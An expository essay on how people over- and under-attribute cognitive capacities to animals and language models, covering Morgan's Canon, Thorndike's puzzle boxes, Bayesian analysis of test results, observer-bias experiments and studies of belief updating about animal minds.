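# Overestimating and Underestimating Intelligence in Animals and AI: How the Errors Are Measured and Corrected

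## Two kinds of error about non-human minds

Researchers who study animals, infants or computer programs often want to know whether their subject has some mental ability, such as counting or remembering where it saw food. They cannot observe the ability directly, so they infer from behaviour whether the subject has it, and they can be wrong in either direction. *Over-attribution* is crediting a system with a cognitive capacity it does not have, and *under-attribution* is denying that it has one it does have. "System" here means anything whose abilities are in doubt, such as a dog, a plant or a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues).

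Both errors happen in classrooms. A student who cheats can do well on a test without knowing the material, and a student who knows the material can do badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use these examples to introduce a distinction that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Performance* is how well a system does on a given test, and *competence* is what it could do under ideal conditions. A teacher who judges by performance alone overestimates the cheat's competence and underestimates the nervous student's. Performance can also fall short of competence because a student lacks pen and paper, as when he fails a problem in his head but solves it immediately once he can write it down.

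A *capacity* is a specific ability that an experimenter can test separately from intelligence in general. One example is tracking hidden objects, which a dog may be doing when it sees a ball roll behind the sofa and goes around to fetch it.

Tests of a capacity nearly always impose *auxiliary task demands*, which are requirements that are not part of the capacity being tested. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the idea with arithmetic. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder. Putting the same sum in a story adds a demand on reading without changing the arithmetic, so a child who can add 8 and 5 may fail when the numbers are presented as apples in two baskets. For infants and animals, the usual obstacles are limited memory and limited control of movement, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024),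 which adds that tests can also overestimate a capacity, since good scores may come from shallow rules of thumb.

An error is a wrong judgement in a particular case, while a bias is a tendency towards one kind of judgement, so a biased observer can still be right. *Anthropomorphic bias* is a readiness to see human-like capacities without enough evidence. *Anthropocentric bias* is applying human standards without justification, and so missing or dismissing competence that takes a non-human form. Someone who sees a cat meowing in front of the fridge and concludes that it is hungry is inferring a mental state from behaviour, and may well be correct. In *The mind behind anthropomorphic thinking*, Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) object that the debate has treated such inferences mainly as a fallacy, when some of them may describe animals more accurately than scientists used to believe.

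### A short history

In *Animal Intelligence*, first published in 1882, the naturalist George John Romanes tried to establish the upper limit of intelligence in each kind of animal. Much of his evidence came from letters and printed reports. He considered relying only on observers known to be competent, but felt sure this would set the limit "too low" because the cleverest animals seldom happen to live with the best observers. He therefore accepted reports from strangers under three rules. Each report had to carry the observer's name. If the observer was unknown, the animal's act had to be so distinct that the observer could hardly have mistaken it. He also looked for similar reports from independent observers.

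Romanes saw one of his best cases himself. His coachman's cat used to jump at the handle of a stable door, hang on with one forepaw, press the thumb-latch with the other and push against the doorpost with her hind legs. Romanes concluded that such cats watch people use the door and then reason, in effect, that a paw might do what a hand does. He admitted that nobody had observed the cats learning to do this, and that they might have learned through repeated trials which part of the handle mattered.

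The American psychologist Edward Thorndike set out to observe animals as they learned. His *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which shares its title with Romanes's book, reprints his experiments of 1898. He thought most writing on the subject was "a eulogy of animals" because writers heard mainly about successes. Nobody reports the many dogs that get lost, but when one gets home from Brooklyn to Yonkers, everyone hears about it. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes, put food outside, and timed how long each cat took to get out by clawing a loop, turning a button or pressing a lever. In the simplest box, one cat took 160 seconds on its first trial, then 30, then 90, and was down to 7 by the twenty-fourth. He interpreted such results as the gradual strengthening of a movement the cat had first made by accident while clawing at everything in reach. He counted a box with an ordinary thumb-latch among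 the hard ones. He suggested that owners of supposedly brilliant pets put them through the same boxes and compare the times.

In one of Thorndike's puzzle boxes, the string that worked the bolt ran outside, where the cat could not see it. In another, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. Even an animal that could reason had no way to work out these solutions, so slow learning in those boxes is poor evidence that cats cannot reason.

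Morgan's Canon and the exposure of Clever Hans also encouraged caution. Morgan's Canon is a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty where a lower one will do. Clever Hans was a horse whose arithmetic turned out to depend on his owner's unwitting cues. John Watson's *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913) went much further, proposing that psychology drop all reference to consciousness, in people as well as animals, and aim to predict and control behaviour. He argued that researchers could assume consciousness to be present or absent anywhere among the animals without changing the experiments at all. A researcher who keeps strictly to this programme, which became known as behaviourism, makes neither error because he makes no judgement about minds, but he also cannot ask whether a dog is thinking of a ball it cannot see.

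Explanations in terms of inner processing returned with the rise of cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recount in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that researchers then began to use cognitive terms even for bees, ants and octopuses. In the past decade, researchers have increasingly done the same for bacteria, plants and slime moulds, which have no neurons.

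By the 1990s some researchers thought that their colleagues' fear of anthropomorphism had itself become a source of error. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) coined *anthropodenial* for "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals", or to the animal-like characteristics of people. A recent example involved Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago, who had picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into the enclosure and carried him to a door. Some scientists attributed this to a confused maternal instinct, since people had raised her and taught her parenting with a stuffed toy. De Waal replied that nobody raises such doubts about a man who rescues a dog.

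De Waal had a point about the double standard, but a single rescue, with nothing to compare it with, can't rule out rival explanations, and neither could the letters to Romanes. More usefully, he suggested treating resemblance to humans as a source of hypotheses. Someone who watches chimpanzees give false alarms may suspect deception, and can then work out what evidence would demonstrate it. He also warned that untrained observers can guess wrong. A visitor may misread the grin of a rhesus monkey, which signals submission. Millière and Rathkopf see both biases in the study of language models. They doubt that entrenching one will cure the other, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober: "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

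### Questions that have an answer

Experiments can correct a judgement only if it is definite enough to be wrong, and answers to "how intelligent is it?" usually are not. Romanes had about half a dozen reports of cats that worked thumb-latches and only one of a dog, and he ranked cats above dogs in understanding mechanical things. Someone who cares more about how well an animal follows a person's wishes might put dogs first. The two could agree on every observation of cats and dogs and still disagree about which is cleverer, because they weigh the abilities differently and no further observation can settle how to weigh them. Thorndike called superior intelligence "a factor too vague to be very serviceable" and wanted to relate differences between animals to attention, memory and muscular skill.

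"Can it track a hidden object?" is a better question because an experimenter can test the answer. An animal that can do this should search where the object went, whatever the object or hiding place, even when no smell or gesture reveals the location.

Psychologists underestimated dogs' ability to track hidden objects and later corrected the mistake. In the early studies that Voudouris and colleagues describe, the experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container to a place the dog could not see, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly, and the researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. Researchers still have to set the criteria, such as how long the object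 stays out of sight and how often the dog must be right. Once they have, the answer no longer depends on what the observer values in an animal.

### What a pass and a failure are worth

Even when a capacity is well defined, a test measures it imperfectly. Hu and Frank point out that a score reflects both the capacity and the ability to understand and carry out the task. Two numbers describe a test's accuracy: *h*, the pass rate among systems that have the capacity, and *f*, the pass rate among systems that lack it. A perfect test would have *h* = 1 and *f* = 0. Auxiliary task demands lower *h*. *Shortcuts*, features of a test that allow right answers without the capacity, raise *f*. For example, an animal may find hidden food by its smell.

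How far a result should move an observer also depends on how probable the capacity seemed beforehand. Call that prior probability *p*. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

P(capacity, given a pass) = *p·h* / [*p·h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*]

P(capacity, given a failure) = *p*·(1 − *h*) / [*p*·(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)]

If 300 of 1,000 systems have the capacity, then *p* = 0.30. On a test with *h* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.20, 240 of those 300 pass and 60 fail. Of the 700 that lack the capacity, 140 pass and 560 fail. Since 240 of the 380 passes come from systems that have the capacity, a pass raises the probability that a system has it from 0.30 to 240/380, or 0.63. Since 60 of the 620 failures also come from systems that have it, a failure lowers the probability to 60/620, or 0.10.

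The experimenter adds a *control condition*, a version of the test that a system should fail, or pass, if a rival explanation of its success is true. Suppose that the control cuts *f* to 0.05. Only 35 of the 700 incapable systems then pass, so a pass raises belief to 240/275, or 0.87. A failure lowers belief by nearly the same amount as before. Suppose instead that *f* stays at 0.20 while heavy task demands cut *h* to 0.40. Then 180 of the 300 capable systems fail alongside 560 incapable ones, and a failure lowers belief only from 0.30 to 180/740, or 0.24.

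| Version of the test | *h* | *f* | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Control against shortcuts | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Heavy task demands | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Control and heavy demands | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

We therefore need controls to interpret a pass and a fair test to interpret a failure. The bottom row matters because a control can add a new demand. For example, if an experimenter seals food in jars to block the smell, the animal must also open the jars. A pass on such a test is still strong evidence of the ability being tested, but a failure is only weak evidence that the animal lacks it.

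Passing two basic tests raises belief to 0.87, the same as passing one test with the control, but only if the two tests are independent. This means that a system that passes the first test without having the capacity is no more likely to pass the second than any other system that lacks it. Running the same test twice does not meet this condition, because a dog that found the food by smell the first time will find it by smell again.

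The figures here are illustrative. Real ones are hard to get because nobody has a group of animals already known to have or lack the ability to track hidden objects. Researchers estimate *f* by removing what the capacity would need and checking whether subjects still succeed. They estimate *h* by testing subjects whose competence nobody doubts, or by removing task demands and checking whether scores rise. The prior is also open to dispute. De Waal holds that when two closely related species act alike, the underlying mental processes are probably alike too, which amounts to giving apes a high *p*. With a prior of 0.70, the probability that an ape has the capacity rises to 0.90 after a pass on the basic test and falls to 0.37 after a failure.

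These terms also make Thorndike's complaint about anecdotes precise. Suppose that cats cannot reason about latches. Among the thousands that paw at doors, a few will still hit the latch by chance, and those are the cats whose owners write letters. Some letters will therefore arrive whether or not cats can reason. If "a letter arrives" counts as the pass, *h* and *f* are both close to 1, and belief stays near 0.30 however striking the story. Romanes's search for independent witnesses protects him against a careless or dishonest correspondent, but not against this selection, because the corroborating letters are selected in the same way as the original.

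## How errors in people's judgements are measured

*Into the Animal Mind* (Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao, 2021) reports an online survey in which 2,342 Americans each saw a picture of one of 36 wild species, ranging from the African elephant to the earthworm. They rated the species from 0 to 10 on 40 abilities, such as solving problems by trial and error or feeling jealousy. The survey found that people rated mammals highest, followed by birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, and credited every species with more intellect than emotion.

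Numerical ratings of animals' abilities show which animals people consider more capable and which abilities they attribute to animals more readily, but they can't show that anyone is wrong. If somebody gives the octopus a 7 for problem-solving, no experiment could establish that the true figure is 4, because the scale has no unit.

A researcher could ask factual questions instead, such as whether elephants recognise themselves in a mirror. Leach, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Changing minds about minds*, considered this, but the science of animal minds is incomplete and disputed, so new findings would keep changing which answers count as correct. They looked for a standard that does not depend on knowing the truth about animals.

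### Belief change compared with Bayes' theorem

Researchers can work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind about whether pigs feel empathy, even if nobody knows the answer. Leach and colleagues borrowed a task from research on political beliefs. A participant rates how certain she is that pigs have a particular capacity, from 0 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly). She then receives a hint that pigs do or do not have it, knowing that the hints are right two times in three. Later she rates her certainty again.

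Suppose she starts at 60, or odds of 60 to 40, which is 1.5 to 1. A hint that pigs have empathy is twice as likely to appear if they have it as if they don't, so it should double the odds to 3 to 1, a certainty of 75. If she answers 65, she has raised her answer 10 points too little. A hint that pigs lack empathy should halve the odds, to a certainty of about 43. If she answers 20, she has lowered it 23 points too much. Both mistakes give pigs less credit than the evidence supports. In the previous section's terms, the hint is a test with *h* = 2/3 and *f* = 1/3, and here everyone knows both numbers.

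Leach and colleagues ran five studies with 2,417 adults in the United Kingdom. In the first two, 401 meat-eaters and 400 people who ate no meat judged pigs on 16 capacities, including planning, tool use and empathy, each with a short description of the relevant behaviour. After seeing all 16 hints, participants judged the capacities again in a new order, without being able to see their earlier answers.

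The table gives the average gap, in standard deviations, between people's second answers and the answers Bayes' theorem prescribes. A negative number means people moved too little toward the hint, and a positive number means they moved too far.

| Who judged | Whom they judged | After a hint that the capacity is present | After a hint that it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat-eaters | Pigs | −0.10 | +0.20 |
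| People who eat no meat | Pigs | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Meat-eaters (second sample) | Pigs | −0.21 | −0.04 (no clear difference from zero) |
| General sample | Invented animals | −0.19 | +0.34 |
| General sample | Invented humans | −0.04 (no clear difference from zero) | +0.18 |

Meat-eaters handled the hints in much the same way as vegetarians and vegans, although they began less convinced that pigs had the capacities, at 62 on average against 68. The popular theory that people play down the minds of animals to feel better about eating them may help explain why meat-eaters started lower, but not why vegetarians and vegans also gave too little weight to evidence in the pig's favour. Among the meat-eaters, scores on a questionnaire about speciesism (valuing beings by their species) did not predict the bias either.

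Leach and colleagues tested whether people distrusted the favourable hints by asking a second sample of 406 meat-eaters how accurate they thought each kind was. These participants trusted the favourable hints more, rating them 74% accurate against 66% for the unfavourable ones. Compared with what their own ratings implied, they revised their judgements 0.36 standard deviations too little after favourable hints and by about the right amount after unfavourable ones.

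Participants believed that the hints about pigs were right two times in three, but a computer had chosen them at random and nobody had checked them against research. A further study therefore used hints that really were right two times in three. In it, 610 meat-eaters judged statements about pigs or dogs, some of which were research findings and others made up. One real finding was that pigs can remember where food is in a complicated maze. One made-up statement was that they recognise their reflection and use it to clean themselves. People again adjusted their judgements too little when a hint confirmed that the animal had an ability (−0.10), and also when a hint rejected a claim that it lacked one (−0.14). It made no difference whether the animal was a pig or a dog.

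Leach and colleagues conclude that people revise their beliefs too much on evidence against animal minds and too little on evidence for them. The underreaction to favourable evidence is better supported, since it appeared in every study of animals. The overreaction to unfavourable evidence did not appear in the second sample of meat-eaters and was small or absent with the genuine and invented statements.

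Regression to the mean could also produce what looks like scepticism. If people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, those that were unusually high the first time will tend to be lower the second time, whatever the hint. The average starting belief was above 60, so this drift would be mostly downwards. Leach and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of data in which the hints had no effect on the second answers, and none produced a difference between the two kinds of hint as large as the real one. They also separately analysed the six capacities on which people had started below 50, where the drift should be upwards. The difference remained but was 0.11, compared with 0.30 for meat-eaters and 0.26 for the others across all 16 capacities. So the bias is probably real, but its size seems to depend on which capacities people judge and how convinced they are to begin with.

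The last study tested whether the bias is specific to animals. Six hundred people read about the "trablans", a fictional group living on a Pacific island. Half read that trablans were surprisingly intelligent animals, and half that they were surprisingly unintelligent humans, which kept the starting beliefs close (63 and 65). The gap between the two columns of the table is 0.53 for the animals and 0.22 for the humans. About two-fifths of the asymmetry therefore appears even when the trablans are described as human, so prejudice against animals can't explain that part. It may explain some or all of the rest, but the two groups also read opposite descriptions of the trablans' intelligence, which could have contributed to the difference.

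The method's main limit is that it takes the starting belief as given. Someone who moves from 95 to 96 after a favourable hint counts as too sceptical because Bayes' theorem gives 97, while someone who moves from 10 to 20 counts as too generous because it gives 18. Leach and colleagues have good evidence that people respond too weakly to favourable evidence about animals, but they do not show that people think too little of pigs, which would require knowing what pigs can do. Their participants were also members of the public reading one-line hints, and scientists weighing an experiment may behave differently.

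### What observers expect to see

Researchers can also detect error by changing what observers believe about an animal without changing the animal. *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes two experiments in which 50 students trained 80 rats. Half the students were told that their rats had been bred for brightness, and half that theirs had been bred for dullness. This was false, but in both experiments the "bright" rats learned better. All the students had reason to want quick learners, because they could not start the next exercise until their rats had finished. One of the two, a maze experiment, became well known through *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (Rosenthal and Fode, 1963).

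At the end of one experiment, Rosenthal told the students what he had done. Those with "dull" rats were impressed that he had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat "was obviously really dull".

Rosenthal thought that the students had changed what the rats did, rather than misread it. He found few mistakes in his experimenters' records, although the more biased experimenters did tend to err in favour of their hypothesis. The cheating he knew of mostly worked against the effect, as when students prodded rats they thought were slow. If he was right, the "dull" rats did learn less, because of how the students treated them. A low opinion of an animal can then produce a low score that seems to confirm it, and a second observer who scored the same rats fairly would still underestimate what they could have learned.

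Rosenthal also found that experimenters sometimes overcorrect. In four of his experiments, the experimenters said beforehand what results they expected. Among 36 who received little or no pay, the results tended to match their expectations, with a median correlation of 0.43. Another 30 had stronger incentives to bias the results, or more explicit instructions to do so, and their results tended to contradict their expectations (−0.21). Rosenthal suggested that some of this second group were asserting their independence or their scientific integrity. Warning people about bias may therefore lead them to make the opposite error.

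Observers who watch a video cannot influence the animal. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in animal behaviour research*, showed veterinary students the same recordings twice, once with correct information about the animals and once with false information. The recordings were slightly altered the second time so that nobody would recognise them. The students saw a higher ratio of friendly to hostile interactions among pigs when they believed the pigs had been bred for good social behaviour. They scored cattle as panting harder when they thought the day had been 5 °C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens from a supposedly organic farm, and the size of this effect was related to their opinions about the welfare of organic and conventional hens. Since the behaviour on screen was the same, the differences must have come from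 what the students believed.

An observer's expectations may bias even a simple count. In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) told each student that a flock of pigeons was either starving or overfed. The students then watched a 62-second video of about 200 pigeons, estimated the share that were feeding, and counted the pecks of two birds of their choice. Of the 81 students in the analysis, those who said they expected hungry birds reported about 11 pecks a minute, and those who said they expected well-fed ones reported about 7. Estimates of the share feeding, supposedly the more subjective measure, showed no clear effect.

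This result is weaker evidence than it looks. Keaney and colleagues assigned the stories at random, but 24 of the 81 students reported an expectation opposite to the story they had received. When Keaney and colleagues compared students by the story they had received, the difference shrank to 1.6 pecks a minute, too small to distinguish from chance. The larger difference depends on the students' own reports, which they gave after watching the video. Having just counted a lot of pecking might well lead a student to say that she had expected hungry birds.

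The usual remedy is blind scoring, in which the person who records the behaviour does not know which group an animal belongs to. Keaney and colleagues cite work by Holman's group, which compared experiments in evolutionary biology and found that studies without blinding reported effects 27% larger in the expected direction than blinded studies. They also cite reviews suggesting that fewer than 15% of empirical papers in life-science journals report blind recording.

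Pet owners usually know what their pet has done when they judge its behaviour, and they often say that a dog looks guilty after it has done something forbidden. Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested 14 dogs in a way that separated what the dog had done from what the owner believed. The owner forbade the dog to take a piece of food and left. The dog then either ate the food or could not, because the experimenter took it away. Some owners returned with false information about what had happened. Dogs whose owners scolded them showed more "guilty" behaviour than dogs whose owners greeted them warmly, whether or not they had eaten the food. A press release on the work, *What really prompts the dog's "guilty look"* (2009), adds that people see guilt in a dog's body language when they believe it has misbehaved.

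In this experiment, innocent dogs were about as likely to show the look as guilty ones, so the look should not change anyone's opinion of what the dog did. This does not prove that dogs never feel guilt, because a dog could know that it had broken a rule and show it in some other way, or not at all. Horowitz removed one popular piece of evidence for guilt, but with only 14 dogs she could have missed a modest difference.

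Experimenters can use the method from the hen videos to study how people judge a computer's words. They show everyone the same reply and tell half the readers that a person wrote it and the other half that a program did. If the first group sees more understanding in the reply, the label caused the difference. The comparison would still not show which group was mistaken, because the first might be overestimating the understanding behind the reply or the second might be underestimating it. The same was true of the hen videos, since nobody knew what the birds felt.

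### Judgements with a known answer

To measure which observers are wrong, and by how much, a researcher needs a question with a known answer, such as whether a dog has eaten a treat. Hecht, who tested dogs and their owners with two colleagues in 2012, reports that owners could not tell from behaviour alone whether their own dog had eaten while they were away.

The pigeon video also has a known answer. Keaney and colleagues picked 35 birds at random, counted their pecks, and put the average for the flock at about 1.3 a minute. Both groups of students had therefore reported far too much feeding. Much of the error came from which birds they chose to watch. About a third of the randomly chosen pigeons never fed, but only a tenth of the students' observations were of birds that didn't feed, so a student could count every peck correctly and still overestimate how much the flock fed. People watch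 the animals that are doing something, much as Thorndike thought that people talk about the dogs that find their way home.

People's judgements of language models are easy to check against known answers, because anyone can give a model an exam that has an answer key. Suppose that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and that users who see its answers but not the key say, on average, that an answer is 85% likely to be correct. These users overestimate its performance by 15 points. But a user who says 70% for every answer is right on average and still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. A full comparison therefore also requires checking whether people are more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

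Users also form beliefs about how a model would answer questions they have not asked yet. Someone who watches a model answer a hard question about contract law may assume that it can add up a restaurant bill. That assumption is usually safe with a lawyer, because we know roughly which abilities go together in people. Researchers can test such assumptions about models by asking people to predict a model's next answers and scoring the predictions. The score measures only beliefs about performance, so users who expected a model to succeed where it failed may still have been right about its competence.

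A few programs are so simple that their competence is known. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. It searched for keywords in what a person typed and fitted the person's own words into stock replies. Some users nevertheless treated it as though it understood them, and people now call this kind of over-attribution the *ELIZA effect*. Anyone can check whether ELIZA understood by reading its rules. The workings of a modern language model are much harder to interpret, so a user's impression that it understands is harder to disprove.

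### Why the direction of error differs

Dog owners see guilt in their dogs that may not be there, while the participants in Leach and colleagues' studies were too slow to credit animals with minds. The same person can do both, because what someone believes is separate from how much new evidence changes that belief.

In the study with genuine and invented statements, for example, people who had not yet received any hints gave statements that credited dogs with some ability a 64% chance of being true, on average, and statements that denied dogs an ability a 43% chance. Half of all the statements were genuine. If the same was true within each kind, the correct average was 50% for both, and people began by thinking too highly of dogs. For pigs the averages were 56% and 50%, closer to the correct value. When people then received hints, they gave too little weight to the ones in the animal's favour,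 for dogs and pigs alike. So they over-attributed abilities in their initial beliefs but under-attributed them in how they revised those beliefs. Leach and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is rough because some of the statements they counted as false merely lacked supporting evidence, and a different choice of statements would have changed the averages.

The direction of the error also depends on what people expect of the particular animal or AI system. An owner who finds a chewed shoe expects the dog to feel guilty, and a student who believes a rat is dull expects it to learn slowly. Neither expectation comes from the animal's behaviour, and the first leads to overestimation while the second leads to underestimation. People reading a chatbot's output can have conflicting expectations, because fluent prose suggests a mind and knowing that a program wrote it suggests there isn't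 one. An experiment may therefore find over-attribution or under-attribution depending on whether the experimenter tells readers that a program wrote the text.

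## Which explanation should be the default

The British polymath Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026) reports that the dog first lifted the latch by accident and learned to repeat the movement after what Morgan called a "happy escape". A visitor who saw only the finished trick might have concluded that the dog understood latches. Observers rarely know an animal's history this well. They often have two explanations that fit what they saw, and have to decide which one to assume until they get better evidence.

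Morgan's Canon, which Lloyd Morgan published in 1894, forbids explaining an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale". Reasoning is high on this scale and associative learning is low. In *associative learning*, repeated experience links two events, or an act with its result, as when a dog links lifting the latch with getting out. Morgan also assumed that any animal with a higher faculty has the lower one too, as *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) points out.

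The Canon does not ban higher explanations, although later readers have often thought it does, as Curry complains in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* quotes Morgan's 1903 restatement, which allowed them where we have "independent evidence" that the animal has the higher process. If his dog had worked out other mechanisms without trial and error, he could have accepted that it reasoned about the gate too. Morgan also respected animals' abilities. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025) describes how he marvelled at a digger wasp that used a pebble as a hammer to pack down the earth over her burrow.

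### Arguments for the Canon

Clatterbuck and Sober trace Morgan's own argument to two assumptions: that any animal with higher faculties also has lower ones, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If association can produce everything dogs do, reasoning would give them no new advantage, so it would not have evolved in them, and we should not credit them with it. Philosophers have generally considered the argument fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober think it is a good argument within Morgan's framework, though they do not set out to defend the Canon itself.

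The argument holds only if association accounts for everything dogs do, but researchers usually apply the Canon to one behaviour at a time. A dog might open a gate by association and still reason about where a rabbit has gone. The assumption about advantages is also doubtful, because some traits evolve as by-products of others.

Most researchers now read the Canon as a rule about simplicity. On this reading, an explanation that uses a lower faculty is simpler, so we should prefer it, all else being equal. But Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and noted that explanations which seem simple often appeal to familiar human traits. For example, "The cat knows how the latch works" is simpler than the associative account, which requires a longer story about accidents and rewards.

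Researchers also disagree about what makes an explanation simple. An animal that only associates is simpler than one that also reasons if we count mental processes, but counting evolutionary changes may lead to the opposite conclusion, as the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 2005. Suppose that people and chimpanzees both solve a problem that their more distant relatives can't, and that people solve it by reasoning about causes. If chimpanzees do the same, the ability need only have evolved once, in a common ancestor, whereas a different new mechanism in chimpanzees would require a second evolutionary change. Counting changes therefore favours the explanation that chimpanzees also reason about causes.

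This argument is weaker when association is enough to solve the problem. Halina notes that nearly all vertebrates can learn by association, as can honeybees and cuttlefish, so chimpanzees would not have needed a new mechanism. Reasoning would then have evolved only once, either before the human and chimpanzee lines split or afterwards in the human line, and we can't determine which by counting evolutionary changes.

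Frans de Waal wants researchers to assume by default that apes are cognitively similar to humans. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, quote the psychologist Daniel Povinelli's objection that the human brain and body changed dramatically over the past four million years or so. If new cognitive systems evolved in that time, researchers who look only for similarities will miss them.

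The Canon can't be justified by saying that lower faculties are more probable. If every animal that reasons can also associate, association must be at least as common as reasoning. But we already know that the dog can associate, and this doesn't tell us whether it can also reason. For example, if 1,000 species can associate and 700 of them can also reason, association is more common than reasoning, but only 300 species have association alone.

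### The Canon as a counterweight

Another argument for the Canon is that people are too ready to see human-like minds, so a rule that leans the other way should bring their judgements closer to the truth.

Dacey, in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, agrees that people anthropomorphise automatically. He thinks we unconsciously interpret animals the way we interpret people, and that simple cues such as eyes, hands or movement at about our own speed can trigger this. But anthropomorphism does not always mislead us, and when it does, we do not always overestimate the animal's intelligence. A 1961 photograph shows Ham, a chimpanzee on his way to a space capsule, with what looks like a happy grin, but in chimpanzees this expression indicates fear. Fear and happiness require much the same intelligence, so preferring explanations that use lower faculties would not correct the mistake.

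Even where people do overestimate animals, a general warning may not help. Dacey cites an experiment on racial bias in which participants briefly saw a black or a white face and then identified an object as a tool or a weapon. Participants who were told to avoid using race made more racially biased errors than those who received no such instruction. In another experiment, planning to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a black face reduced participants' bias, but planning to think "accurate" did not. Dacey thinks the Canon resembles the instructions that failed, because it requires an unbiased judgement without giving people information that would help them make one. In Ham's case, people need to know what a grin means among chimpanzees.

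The experiments tested split-second reactions to faces, whereas a scientist may take months to choose between two explanations. They are therefore a reason to test whether the Canon reduces bias, but they do not show that it fails. Dacey's stronger argument is that anthropomorphism can affect how an experiment is designed and how its results are recorded, and a rule for choosing between explanations comes too late to correct either. Blind scoring is applied during recording, so it can address bias at that stage.

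A default meant to correct a bias also has to oppose the bias people actually have. The participants in Leach and colleagues' studies gave too little weight to evidence in animals' favour, so a rule that made them even more reluctant to accept such evidence would increase their error.

### Absence as the null hypothesis

Statistical methods can also make the absence of an ability the default. Researchers normally start with a *null hypothesis* and reject it only if their data would be improbable if it were true. In research on animal minds, the null hypothesis is usually that the animal lacks the ability. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. Psychology students learn that Type I errors are worse, which seems to imply that over-attribution is worse than under-attribution.

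Andrews and Huss argue that this does not follow. A researcher who fails to reject the null hypothesis has only declined to say that chimpanzees have some ability. If she then says that they lack it, she is making a further claim, which could equally be false. If the chimpanzees do have the ability, Andrews and Huss call her claim a Type IIA error. They use *anthropectomy* for the bias towards denying animals human-like traits, and they find such denials throughout the sceptics' writing. For example, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli concluded in a 2008 paper that a human way of reinterpreting the world in symbols had evolved only in our lineage, and that other animals "didn't (and still don't) get it".

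A sceptic could avoid this error by staying agnostic, but Andrews and Huss see no good reason to make absence the null hypothesis. One textbook recommends choosing the dull or disappointing outcome as the null, but people disagree about which outcome that is. Some would be amazed if chimpanzees could read minds, while others would be just as amazed if such close relatives of ours could not.

Researchers usually treat guessing as the null hypothesis because it predicts an exact score. A dog that is guessing between two boxes should be right half the time, while the hypothesis that it can track hidden objects predicts only that it will do better than that. This makes guessing convenient to test against, but no more likely to be true. In the opening example, a failure on the test with heavy task demands lowered belief in the ability only from 0.30 to 0.24, so a researcher who reported that the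 ability was absent would be going far beyond that result.

The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argues for having no default. Under his principle of *evidentialism*, we accept neither explanation until we have sufficient evidence. Dacey replies that anthropomorphism can also affect how much evidence we consider sufficient. Someone who already sees happiness in Ham's face will need little evidence to conclude that he was happy. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating their prior and their estimates of *h* and *f* before the experiment. Their estimates may still be biased, but critics can see and dispute them.

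*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* instead encourages researchers to follow their own hunches, arguing that the field benefits when people with opposite biases compete. This should work if the two sides can agree on which results would settle their disagreement. Otherwise, each side may keep collecting results that it finds convincing.

### Associative explanations without the Canon

In *Simple minds*, Heyes uses research on cooperation in chimpanzees to warn against two mistakes. *Association-blindness* is failing to consider that associative learning might explain complex behaviour. *Simple-mindedness* is assuming that associative explanations are better than more cognitive ones. Heyes wants researchers to take associative learning seriously because it is widespread, which is evidence that a given animal may be using it. This reason doesn't depend on associative learning being simple, and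 it doesn't mean researchers should choose the associative explanation if both kinds fit the behaviour.

She recommends spelling out both explanations until they predict different results, then running the experiment. Suppose a chimpanzee unlocks a door for a companion when a tray of food takes two chimpanzees to pull. It may understand that it needs help, or it may have learned only that food tends to follow when a companion comes in. If it has learned only that, it should unlock the door just as readily when it can pull the tray alone. If it unlocks the door only when it needs help, this associative explanation is wrong. It might still have learned a more elaborate association, that a companion's arrival brings food only with certain trays. To rule that out, the experimenter would need to use a tray it has never seen. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition* likewise argues that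 general principles such as the Canon are unlikely to bring much progress.

Researchers can also go wrong by comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of human intelligence. The philosopher Cameron Buckner named this error *anthropofabulation* in 2013. *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition* (Scotto, 2024) pairs it with another double standard, applying Morgan's Canon to animals but not to people. For example, someone might dismiss Morgan's dog because it learned from a lucky accident, but forget how much they learned about their own phone by pressing things to see what happened.

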